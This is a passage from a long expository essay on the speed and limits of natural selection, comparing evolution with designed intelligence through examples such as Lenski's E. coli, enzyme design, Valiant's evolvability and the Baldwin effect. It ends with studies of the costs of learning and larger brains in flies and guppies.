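Waiting for the mutation can take even longer. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA bases. At that rate, a particular mutation appears about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If only 2% of these mutations succeed, a successful one takes about 5,000 generations to appear.

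These figures describe one mutation at a time, but many can spread at once. In 1999, the physicist David MacKay estimated how much information an entire population could gain in a generation. He imagined a genome with G sites, each either good or bad, and a population that doubles each generation before the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation, which is enough information to choose between two equally likely options. If it reproduces sexually, it can gain roughly √G bits.

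The difference arises because sex keeps producing a wide range of genomes. If 10,000 sites are good or bad at random, an average genome has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Killing the less fit half raises the average by about 40. Without sex, the survivors' offspring are near-copies of their parents, so the variation soon runs out and further gains depend on new mutations. With sex, offspring combine good sites from two parents in new ways, so selection can raise the average again. In MacKay's model, nearly all 10,000 sites become good in roughly 250 generations.

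Real populations probably evolve much more slowly than this, because genes interact and many deaths have nothing to do with genes. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) repeats Worden's 1995 result that the information expressed in a part of an organism typically grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. This differs from MacKay's estimate partly because Worden's limit depends on the selection acting on one part, such as the eye, while MacKay's estimate is for a whole genome under severe selection.

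Yudkowsky's attempt to set a limit shows how easily such calculations go wrong. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he assumed that mammals gain at most one bit per generation and concluded that copying errors would overwhelm selection in any genome with more than 100 million meaningful bases (25 megabytes). His simulation did not support this, and he added a note saying the calculation had failed. The programmer Wei Dai found that the amount of information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate.

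MacKay's estimate explains Dai's result. If errors spoil a fraction u of a genome's G sites each generation, and selection can repair about √G sites, then errors and repairs balance when uG = √G, or G = 1/u². For an error rate of one in 100 million, that is 10 million billion sites, far more than the 3 billion bases in the human genome.

### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Richard Lenski has studied natural selection in the laboratory since 1988, when he founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Each day, his team moves 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply 100-fold before the glucose runs out. The team also freezes samples and can revive them years later. Over 50,000 generations, a typical population became about 70% fitter than its ancestor, and most pairs of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent.

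The medium contains about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* cannot normally take up citrate when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008) that one population had evolved this ability by about 31,500 generations. Lenski wrote in 2017 that none of the other 11 populations had done so after 66,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each.

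The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. A mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a second copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that this gave the cells an advantage of only 2.2%, because they could use a small fraction of the citrate. Later mutations let their descendants use all of it, and by 33,000 generations these bacteria dominated the population.

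Leon and colleagues then inserted the active gene into bacteria frozen earlier in the experiment. In the original ancestor, it seemed to give an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could measure. But mutations that improved growth on glucose gave larger advantages at that time, so any early citrate-eaters would probably have lost out to bacteria with those mutations. The 2s formula ignores such competition. The active gene was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from between the ancestor and the first citrate-eaters, and it reduced fitness by more than 20% in five of them. Some lineages had adapted to glucose in ways that closed off citrate, a much larger supply of food. Citrate use became likely only after further mutations had made the gene useful again and improvement on glucose had slowed.

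The long wait in Lenski's experiment was partly due to the conditions. In 2016, Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in media where citrate was almost the only food, and mutants that could use it appeared in as few as 12 generations. These bacteria had no more foresight than Lenski's, but the researchers used their own foresight to choose conditions in which the first step toward using citrate gave an immediate advantage.

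### What selection cannot do

Unlike a chess player, who may give up a pawn to win a queen three moves later, natural selection does not favor a fitness-reducing mutation for what it might make possible. For this reason, *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* says that most populations are likely to take only evolutionary paths with no harmful steps.

In small populations, a slightly harmful mutation can spread by chance. A mutation with a 1% disadvantage has practically no chance of spreading through a population of a million. In a population of 50, its chance is about 1.2%, compared with 2% for a mutation that has no effect. If it does spread, it may make a useful mutation possible later, but that possibility doesn't make it more likely to spread.

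Selection also cannot scrap a design and start again. The recurrent laryngeal nerve carries signals from the brain to the voice box. On the left side of the human body, it runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the aorta and comes back up. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. The corresponding nerve in fish runs fairly directly to the gills, passing behind an artery. As the neck lengthened in our ancestors and the heart moved further from the head, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each slight lengthening of the nerve did little harm, whereas moving it to the other side of the artery would have required a sudden change in how the embryo develops.

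An engineer could disconnect a badly placed cable and reroute it, because a machine can stay out of use during repairs. But every one of a giraffe's ancestors had to function well enough to reproduce.

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the retina as another example of a design that no human engineer would have copied. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole that causes the blind spot. In octopus eyes, the fibres lie behind these cells. This example is less clear, because the vertebrate arrangement also gives the light-sensitive cells a good blood supply, and some cells in the retina guide light through the layers in front.

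Zuckerkandl suggests that simplicity is often a better sign of deliberate design than complexity. The laryngeal nerve's indirect route fits this idea, but old software has plenty of detours too, because programmers also have to keep a system running while they change it.

### Yudkowsky's engineers and Orgel's rule

Yudkowsky uses these limits to argue that humans are far better designers than evolution. One of his examples is parts that depend on each other. If mutation B gives a 5% advantage only to individuals that also have mutation A, and 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. So A usually has to become common independently of B before B can spread. A programmer, by contrast, can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

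The programmer can also learn from a single test, identify which part is causing a problem and publish the solution for others to use. Species usually cannot borrow solutions from each other. A fox cannot acquire a snake's venom, for example, although bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species. *An Alien God* describes evolution as many separate processes, one for each breeding population, that often work against each other. For instance, rabbits become better at escaping from foxes while foxes become better at catching them.

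The comparison is fair about how much a single trial can achieve, but less fair about overall results, because selection has run vast numbers of trials at once for billions of years. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly. He also quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said that an hour of a graduate student's work can achieve things that would take evolution more than a billion years. This is plausible for some tasks, but she said it at a dinner and wasn't reporting a measurement.

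The British chemist Leslie Orgel is famous for remarking that evolution is cleverer than you are. He meant this as a warning to biologists, not as a claim that evolution thinks. Biologists sometimes declare that a trait is useless or that selection could not have produced it, when they may simply have failed to think of its use or of how selection could have produced it.

A computer experiment from the 1990s illustrates this. Adrian Thompson wanted a small electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. He started with random designs on a reconfigurable chip, then kept and varied the best ones for thousands of generations. The final circuit worked, but it performed worse when he disabled some parts that had no wired connection to the output. It apparently relied on physical effects in the chip that a human designer would have avoided or never considered.

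Yudkowsky and Orgel can both be right. Even if each step of selection is crude, an expert may be unable to predict what a billion such steps will produce.

### Evolving an enzyme or designing one

Biochemists can now compare the two methods by using each to make enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. In directed evolution, researchers make many mutants of an enzyme, measure how well each one works, and use the best as parents for the next round. In computational design, they calculate in advance which sequence of amino acids should fold into a protein that does the job.

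A common test of enzyme design is the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. Early designed enzymes for it worked poorly. In 2013, Blomberg and colleagues reported that 17 rounds of directed evolution had improved one of them more than 100-fold. In 2025, Listov and colleagues published designs that needed no rounds of mutation and screening. The best differed from every known natural protein by more than 140 mutations, and the team improved it further by redesigning one amino acid.

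| Enzyme for the Kemp elimination | Efficiency (per molar per second) | Top speed (reactions per second) |
|---|---|---|
| After 17 rounds of directed evolution (2013) | about 230,000 | about 700 |
| Computational design (2025) | 12,700 | 2.8 |
| The same design with one more amino acid redesigned (2025) | more than 100,000 | 30 |

The improved design comes within about a factor of two of the evolved enzyme in efficiency, which describes how well an enzyme works when the molecule it acts on is scarce. The evolved enzyme is still more than 20 times faster at top speed, which describes how fast an enzyme works when that molecule is plentiful.

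In another 2025 paper, Lauko and colleagues used AI to design enzymes that break ester bonds. Breaking the bond takes several steps, and the enzyme has to be the right shape for each one. Their best design reached an efficiency of 220,000 on a test molecule that breaks easily. Acetylcholinesterase, a natural enzyme that breaks an ester bond in nerve signalling, exceeds 100 million on the molecule it evolved to break.

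The designers are catching up quickly, but neither method relies on intelligence or evolution alone. The evolved Kemp enzyme began as a computational design, and people chose the reaction and decided which mutants to keep. Listov and colleagues assembled their designs from fragments of natural proteins, and AI design programs are trained on the structures of evolved proteins. The table does compare how well the two methods make the final improvements to an enzyme. Trial and selection still have an advantage at that stage, probably because tiny movements of atoms affect the speed of a reaction and are hard to calculate.

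### The argument from evolution, step by step

The sound part of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Living things contain complex designs that work, such as eyes and enzymes.
2. Natural selection acting on chance mutations produced these designs.
3. Natural selection does not represent future results and choose among them.
4. Therefore, complex working designs can arise without foresight.

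The second premise leaves out chance and the physics of growing tissue, which also shape organisms, but adding them would not introduce foresight. Some writers describe selection as a kind of learning, so they may reject the conclusion that no intelligence was involved. They can still accept this argument, because it is about foresight.

Intelligence can add a lot to producing something that can also arise without it. Critics who want to show that people overrate intelligence have to assume otherwise, though they rarely say so. People can walk from London to Rome, but that does not show that trains add little. To know what trains add, one has to compare journeys with and without them, and the same is true of intelligence. Van Hofwegen and colleagues saw within 12 generations what had taken more than 30,000 in Lenski's flasks, because they understood which conditions would favour it.

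Selection has produced far more complex designs than people have, so a more cautious critic could argue that intelligence cannot be the main source of complexity on Earth. This is true of the past, but selection began more than three billion years before people existed, so we can learn little from the totals about what intelligence adds once it exists. The long survival of lineages without brains doesn't settle this either, because it shows how long a design can last, not how quickly anyone could improve it.

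The critics' best evidence comes from problems where people cannot predict what will work. The Kemp enzyme is one, and drug discovery has many others. An intelligent person may do best there by running many trials and keeping what works. These cases show the limits of foresight alone and support Kelly's complaint about "thinkism". They do not show that intelligence adds little, because someone still has to recognise that trials are the better method, decide what to measure and build the equipment.

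Although natural selection is slow, it has produced things that no engineer can yet design from scratch, such as an eye that grows from a single cell.

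## Whether evolution can itself be called intelligent

An eye can evolve without foresight, but critics of intelligence usually claim more broadly that evolution has worked without intelligence of any kind. Some researchers dispute this because they think natural selection is itself a form of learning. Animals with brains have also influenced evolution by picking up new habits and choosing mates, and people have influenced it by breeding crops and livestock.

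### Selection and Bayes' rule

The simplest mathematical model of selection is the replicator equation, which gives each type's share of the population in the next generation:

new share = old share × fitness of the type / average fitness

Suppose three types of bacteria make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of a population and have fitnesses of 1, 1 and 2. The average fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the new shares are about 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33.

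Bayes' rule tells someone how to revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses after seeing new evidence:

new probability = old probability × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / overall probability of the evidence

A doctor might give a rash a 0.5 probability of being an allergy, 0.3 of being eczema and 0.2 of being an infection. If a test result is twice as likely with an infection as with either of the others, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33, the same as the bacteria's shares. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, credits Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi with noticing this match independently in 2009.

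*Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) argues that any process involving a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition, and that natural selection is therefore an example. But money can follow the same equation as a Bayesian update. If someone puts £50, £30 and £20 into three investments and only the third doubles in value, their shares of the total change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. A stranger who saw the change could work out which investment had done best, but the investments have not inferred anything. Iacovacci makes the general point that many systems follow this equation without being cases of inference. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of the replicator equation.

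The match also fails when a type's fitness depends on how common its rivals are. If males are rare, parents that produce mostly sons tend to have more grandchildren, but they lose this advantage as males become common. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) points out that Bayes' rule has no equivalent of this dependence. For example, the chance that an infected patient tests positive does not depend on how strongly the doctor suspects an infection.

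Another difference is that evolution can lose improvements by chance. A mutation with a 1% advantage usually dies out soon after it arises, whereas a doctor who follows Bayes' rule never accidentally drops a hypothesis that the evidence favours.

Mutation does not fit Bayes' rule either, because the rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, whereas a mutation can introduce a type that did not exist before. Iacovacci describes a closer parallel, found by Akyıldız in 2017, between evolution and the methods engineers use to track a moving object such as a submarine. At each step, the tracker allows for the chance that the submarine has moved, then adjusts its estimate using the latest sonar reading. Mutation corresponds to the allowance for movement, and selection to the adjustment. But a good tracker bases the allowance on how submarines move, while mutations arise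 whether or not the environment is changing.

Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments. Each mutant offspring is like a treated patient and its parent like an untreated one, so the difference in their fitness measures the effect of the mutation. In the example above, average fitness rises from 1.2 to 1.33 in one generation. Without mutation, the rise always equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, here 0.16 / 1.2. If a tenth of the third type's offspring mutated into the first type, the average would reach only 1.3. In Iacovacci's formula, the shortfall is the causal effect of those mutations.

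The formula assumes a very large population of asexual organisms in an unchanging environment. Even under these assumptions, the comparison with an experiment is incomplete, because the mutants leave more or fewer offspring without anyone reading the results.

### What selection can learn

In 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked a more precise question. If evolution is a kind of learning, what can it learn?

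In his model, an organism's genes determine how it responds to each combination of conditions, and its performance depends on how often it gives the ideal response. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, and selection favours those that perform better. A class of rules is evolvable if a population can get close to any rule in the class with a feasible number of organisms and generations, meaning a number that doesn't grow too fast as conditions are added. Doubling with every extra condition, for example, would be too fast.

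Suppose a bacterium should make an enzyme only when sugars A, B and C are all present, and each is present half the time, independently of the others. A bacterium that always makes the enzyme is right 1/8 of the time. One that makes it whenever A is present is right 5/8 of the time, and one that requires both A and B is right 7/8 of the time. Each step towards the ideal rule brings a benefit, so selection can lead to that rule.

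Now suppose that the bacterium should make the enzyme only when an odd number of the three sugars is present. A bacterium that ignores C and makes the enzyme when an odd number of A and B is present is right exactly half the time, and so is one that applies the same kind of rule to any other wrong set of sugars. Getting closer to the right set brings no benefit, so selection can find it only by chance.

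Valiant proved that evolution can learn "all present" rules when every combination of conditions is equally common, but cannot learn "odd number" rules. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) goes through the proof for "all present" rules, in which mutations add a condition to the rule, remove one or swap one for another. Swaps are useful because an irrelevant condition can get into the rule early. In the paper's example, a bacterium that requires A and an unrelated sugar D is right 3/4 of the time, more often than one that requires A alone, so D may have to be replaced later.

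Other researchers have since extended the positive result to any mix of conditions, for organisms that can respond by degrees (*A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, 2010). According to *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), some rules that look simple still cannot evolve unless the mix is favourable, including those of the form "respond if the weighted sum of the conditions is high enough".

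The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvable rules are the ones a certain restricted learner can find, a result set out in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). This learner never sees an individual example with its correct answer. It can only propose a rule and find out roughly how well the rule's answers correlate with the correct ones. A learner that does see examples with their answers can easily learn "odd number" rules. Even with 100 possible sugars, it can usually find the rule from a little over 100 random examples by solving a set of equations.

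Valiant's model supports the claim that selection learns, but also shows that it is a weak learner. His original version leaves out sexual reproduction, so it does not give the exact limits for most animals. The model also shows why "learning" in the mathematical sense is a poor substitute for "intelligence", because a process can learn in this sense and still be unable to solve a problem that students routinely solve by hand.

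### Gene networks that generalise

Watson and Szathmáry (2016) make the bolder claim in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution may use past experience to do better in the future, which could explain why its products look so intelligent. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that, on the conventional view, selection cannot adapt organisms to an environment they have not yet encountered.

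They propose that evolution changes which variations are likely to arise. In *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2017), Watson gives the example of an animal's legs. If front and hind legs vary separately, growing taller takes several mutations, and an animal with only its front legs lengthened may be worse off. But if earlier evolution has linked the legs, one mutation can lengthen them all.

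In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on simulated insects. Each insect had four body parts, and each part had two useful forms, such as front wings present or absent. Four traits determined the form of each part, and most combinations of those traits gave a useless form between the two. One component of an insect's genotype set how active each gene was at the start of development, and the other set how strongly the genes switched each other on or off as the insect grew.

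Four parts, each with two possible forms, make 16 possible insects. Kouvaris and colleagues set aside eight that were exact opposites of the others and treated the remaining eight as the full set of targets. Only three of these served as environments during evolution. In the main comparison, the simulation ran for 9 million generations, and the favoured target changed every 20,000. A mutation spread only if it raised fitness in the current environment. Fitness increased with the adult's resemblance to the current target and was reduced by any penalty for the connections between genes.

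The researchers then froze the connections, started development from 5,000 random patterns of gene activity, and counted how often each adult appeared. When selection did not penalise connections, the networks mostly produced the three insects that selection had favoured, and less often produced new ones from the set. Their ability to produce the whole set had improved at first, then declined as evolution continued. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that the system memorises its examples and misses the pattern behind them.

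Adding random noise to the targets helped a little, as did a penalty that favoured weak connections. With a penalty that favoured fewer connections, the networks produced all eight insects, including the five that selection had never favoured. The traits that make up a wing went together in every environment, so the connections between them were useful enough to outweigh the penalty. A connection between wings and antennae was useful in only some environments, so the penalty removed it. This worked with the penalty set to 0.22, but at 0.4 the networks learned nothing useful.

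The speed of environmental change mattered too. When the target changed every two generations, the population settled on a compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed every 4 million generations, the population adapted to the first target and could not produce the others.

This is a good counterexample to the view that selection can never prepare organisms for unfamiliar environments, but every unfamiliar insect was a new combination of familiar parts. If a later environment had favoured something between a wing and no wing, the evolved connections would have been a handicap, because they made intermediate forms rare. The networks did well because the later environments resembled the earlier ones in a way the researchers had chosen.

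Other simulations give similar results. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found that simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules adapted quickly to new goals that combined subgoals they had encountered before. *How to fit in* criticises earlier work for borrowing assumptions from artificial neural networks, such as allowing negative concentrations, that do not suit real genes. Cells in its more realistic model could still sometimes respond well to conditions they had never encountered.

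There is less evidence from real organisms. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* mentions species of *Pheidole* ants that do not normally produce the huge workers called supersoldiers. Researchers induced them to do so in the laboratory, which suggests that the ants had kept the ability unused for 45 to 60 million years. This would be impressive memory but not generalisation, and the ants may have kept much of the machinery because they also use it to make ordinary soldiers.

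Human foresight is also based on past experience, as a defender of Watson could point out, but a chess player can imagine a bad move and reject it without losing the game. Kouvaris's networks could only produce an insect, which then did well or badly. Watson himself says that thinking ahead is not what he calls intelligent in evolution.

### Does evolution have a goal?

Besides learning, a process might be called intelligent because it can reach a goal by different means. The biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher David Resnik define intelligence this way, following William James. In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), they argue that intelligence comes in degrees and does not require consciousness. They count even a thermostat as an agent. In their view, a system has a goal whenever treating it as if it had one helps people predict and control it.

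They apply this mainly to cells and tissues. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes a flatworm placed in a solution of barium, which blocks channels that its cells need. Its head bursts, and it grows a new one that tolerates barium. The flatworm does this by changing the activity of a few genes, although nothing in its evolutionary history had prepared it for barium.

Natural selection itself fits the definition less well. Sight, for example, was never a goal to be reached or restored. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, which resembles reaching one goal by different means, but many cave fish lost their eyes, also through evolution. Reproduction is a better candidate for a goal, and biologists make good predictions by asking what would help an organism leave more offspring. But that would be the organism's goal rather than selection's.

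Levin's paper also suggests judging intelligence by whether a system can move away from its goal in order to reach it, as a dog does when it walks around a fence to get food on the other side. Selection does badly on this test because it cannot favor a change that is harmful now but would be useful later.

However, someone who accepts Levin's definition has another reason to reject the critics' premise. If cells can pursue goals, selection has acted on intelligent material since very early in the history of life. Levin and Resnik cite simulations in which evolution was faster when developing organisms could solve some problems themselves.

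Others question whether selection was the only source of design. In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens, Levin, Watson and colleagues (2024) describe another possible source, which they call natural induction. It can occur in a network of many weights joined by springs that cannot all be at their preferred length at once. After a knock, the weights settle into a compromise that leaves some springs stretched. If stretched springs slowly give way, the network will return to that compromise more easily. Buckley and colleagues show that after many knocks, such a network tends to settle into compromises with less strain than those it found at first. Nothing in the network reproduces, so this is not natural selection.

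*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* endorses natural induction as a complement to selection. But reducing strain in a network is different from producing an organism that can feed itself, and showing that the process can happen does not show how much it contributed to living things. If it contributed a lot, the premise that selection produced life's designs would need revising, but the conclusion that they arose without foresight would still hold, because a network of springs does not plan.

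### When learning comes first

Even if evolution is not intelligent, intelligent animals might have directed part of it. In 1896, the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could guide evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. An animal that learns a useful behaviour is more likely to survive. If the behaviour stays useful, descendants that need less practice to learn it have an advantage, so the behaviour can gradually become more innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

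In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated how learning can guide evolution. Each organism had 20 switches, each controlled by one gene. A gene could set its switch correctly, set it wrongly or leave it open for the organism to set during its life. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, about half of the genes left their switches open, a quarter set them correctly and a quarter set them wrongly. An organism benefited only if all 20 switches were correct, so having 19 correct was no better than having none.

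Each organism tried random settings for its open switches, up to 1,000 times, and stopped if it found the right combination. Its fitness was:

1 + 19n / 1,000

where n is the number of tries it had left. An organism that succeeded on its 100th try had a fitness of 18.1, and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1.

Without learning, evolution would have had to find one combination among about a million, with no sign that it was getting close. Learning provides that sign, because an organism with 10 correct genes and 10 open ones needs about 1,000 tries on average to find the combination, while one with 11 correct and 9 open needs about 500. Each extra correct gene halves the search, so selection can favour it.

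Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no wrong genes, and most of these would have had too many open switches to succeed. But an organism that did succeed could be up to 20 times as likely to reproduce. Within a few dozen generations, wrong genes had almost disappeared. Many open genes remained because replacing them would have added little fitness. An organism with five open switches needs about 32 tries to succeed, which gives it a fitness of 19.4 out of a possible 20.

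Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that selection alone could hardly solve, so their result shows what learning can do in a favourable case. Where selection can already reward partial success, learning may slow evolution down by hiding the differences between good and bad genes. Their organisms also had no more foresight than selection does. They flipped switches at random, adding only the ability to recognise success and stop. The simulation is therefore evidence that simple learning can steer evolution, but it provides little evidence about general intelligence.

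### Mate choice and domestication

Animals also affect evolution by choosing mates. In 1982, Malte Andersson published an experiment on long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya, whose males have tails about half a metre long. He cut the tails of some males short and glued the pieces onto others. The males with lengthened tails attracted more females to nest in their territories than males with shortened or normal tails did. If tail length is heritable, such choices will lengthen the tails of later generations until the harm from a longer tail outweighs the benefit.

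Animals with nervous systems do the selecting here, so minds played some part in the evolution of these tails. But a female that prefers a long tail does not need to know how her choice will affect her descendants, and her preference is itself at least partly a product of evolution. Bees similarly shape the evolution of flowers by returning to the ones that reward them.

People can breed animals for a purpose. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut later reported that 18% of pups were in the tamest category by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. These foxes sought human contact and behaved much like dogs. Although the mutations were still accidental, Belyaev used foresight in the full sense, because he had imagined a tame fox before one existed and chose parents accordingly.

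Much domestication probably began with less planning. The ears of wild wheat shatter when ripe and scatter their grain. Early farmers who cut the stalks would have gathered more grain from the few plants whose ears stayed whole, and then sown some of it. Over many generations, this would have made non-shattering wheat common even if nobody intended it. Darwin called such cases unconscious selection.

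These examples refute the claim that intelligence never influenced evolution, but they cover a small part of evolution's history. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, while animals with nervous systems probably appeared around 600 million years ago and farming began about 11,000 years ago. For more than four-fifths of the history of life, there were no brains to learn habits or choose mates, yet evolution produced the genetic code, photosynthesis and cells with nuclei during that time.

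Something that arrives late in evolution can still have large effects. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that livestock outweigh all wild mammals by more than ten to one. People produced this imbalance in a tiny fraction of the time that mammals have existed. The late arrival of minds therefore supports critics who say that evolution did not need them, but not those who say that minds make little difference.

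### What depends on the definition

If learning from feedback is enough for intelligence, natural selection is slightly intelligent. If intelligence also requires a goal, as it does for Legg and Hutter and for Levin, the answer depends on whether a tendency to favour reproduction counts as a goal. Psychologists who study g cannot ask the question in their own terms, because they compare individuals and there is only one history of life to compare.

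The argument about foresight holds under all of these definitions, so anyone arguing from evolution can avoid the dispute over the word "intelligence" by saying "without foresight" or "mostly without brains" instead of "without intelligence".

If selection counts as intelligent under the broad definition, eyes and enzymes are achievements of intelligence, so critics who say people overrate intelligence cannot cite them as things that arose without it. But eyes and enzymes don't show the value of human intelligence either, because no human-like thinking went into them. Calling evolution intelligent leaves open how much an animal gains from a brain that can learn and plan.

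## What learning and large brains cost and return in evolution

A brain that can learn and plan needs a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Natural selection favours such a brain only while the animals that have it leave more offspring than those that don't. Biologists have measured the drawbacks and benefits in insects, fish, birds and mammals, so they can partly test the claim that people overrate intelligence as a means of survival. Learning and brain size need separate tests, because even a fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, can learn.

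### When learning pays

Dornhaus compares two kinds of bee in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*. Some solitary bees in the American Southwest feed on a single species of cactus, and they recognise and handle its flowers without learning how. A young bumble bee may take a long time to learn what a flower is and how to get food from it, but it can learn to feed from almost any kind of flower.

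Learning requires nerve tissue, which an animal has to build and maintain even if it never learns anything. Dornhaus suggests that the time and mistakes involved in learning may be a bigger drawback, since a bee that is still gathering information collects little food.

A simple model shows when the cost is worth paying. Suppose a bee makes 100 trips in its life, and on each trip either red or blue flowers contain nectar. Over many generations, red is right on a fraction f of trips. A bee that hatches with a fixed preference for red therefore succeeds on 100f trips on average. A learner spends its first ten trips sampling at random and succeeds on five of them. Experience then leads it to the right colour on a fraction r of the other 90, so its average is:

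5 + 90r

If r is 0.95, the learner succeeds on 90.5 of 100 trips and beats the other bee only if red is right less than 90.5% of the time. The cactus bee's flower is almost always right, so that bee would do worse by learning. Learning is also useless if the colours are equally common and switch at random from trip to trip, because r is then 0.5 and the learner does no better than a bee that guesses. A shorter life also makes learning less useful. With r at 0.95, a bee that makes only 20 trips and samples on ten of them succeeds on 14.5, or 72.5%, so it benefits from learning only if red is right less often than that.

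The benefits of learning therefore outweigh its drawbacks when the best action changes too fast for genetic evolution to keep up, but experience or other cues still predict it. Sticklebacks fit this pattern. Dornhaus reports that those living near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, while those in open water, where there are no reliable landmarks, never evolved the skill.

Even useful skills can be very narrow. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own when the two look almost identical, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young. This is probably because they reject so many cuckoo eggs that few chicks hatch, so there is little selection for recognising a cuckoo chick.

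### Breeding flies that learn better

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations under conditions that favoured learning. The flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they chose again, with no quinine in either, and the researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. The bitter flavour alternated between generations, so an inborn liking for one fruit did not help for long. The flies evolved to learn faster and remember longer.

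If better learning had no drawbacks, wild flies would probably have evolved it already. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from populations bred for better learning competed less well for scarce food than larvae from control populations. They had this disadvantage whether or not they used their ability to learn.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning lived about 15% shorter lives. They also found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appears in both directions, it is unlikely to be an accident of one breeding experiment. According to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), flies that adapted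 to poor food also became worse at learning.

The cost is not always this large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps that researchers bred to learn quickly. The wasps lived as long as the controls, laid as many eggs and had as much body fat. But their learning ability gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests a small cost that the measurements did not detect. The wasps lived in comfortable conditions, whereas the fly larvae had to compete for food.

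Learning can also bring direct benefits. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* mentions an experiment in which grasshoppers that learned better grew faster.

### Breeding guppies with larger brains

In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend an experiment in which they bred guppies for brain size relative to body size. They bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each of three separate populations. After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains about 9% bigger.

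To test learning, the researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of a female's tank and a card with four at the other, and always fed her near the card with the same number. They then showed her the cards without food and recorded which way she swam first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that these females might have been hungrier or preferred one number of symbols from the start.

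Kotrschal and colleagues replied that all the fish had eaten every day, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference (P = 0.192, compared with P = 0.006 after training). This makes Healy and Rowe's explanations less likely, but a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no difference. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) also found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size made no difference to how 96 females learned when the rewarded choice kept switching. Larger brains seem to help guppies with some kinds of learning but not all.

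The large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about 19% fewer offspring in their first brood, but the females survived better when they lived with predators. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that 50.2% of large-brained females were still alive after 20 weeks, compared with 43.6% of small-brained ones, a relative advantage of about 15%. Large-brained males had no survival advantage.

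If these effects on females multiplied, a large-brained female would leave 1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93 times as many young, a loss of 7%. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different experiments and the first brood may not be typical. But it shows how a drawback can outweigh a real benefit. Where predators are rarer, the loss would presumably be larger.

Guppies may also be a special case. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory that human ancestors evolved smaller guts to free energy for larger brains, was wary of applying the guppy result to other species. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she called for similar research on mammals such as mice.

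### Brains and survival in the wild

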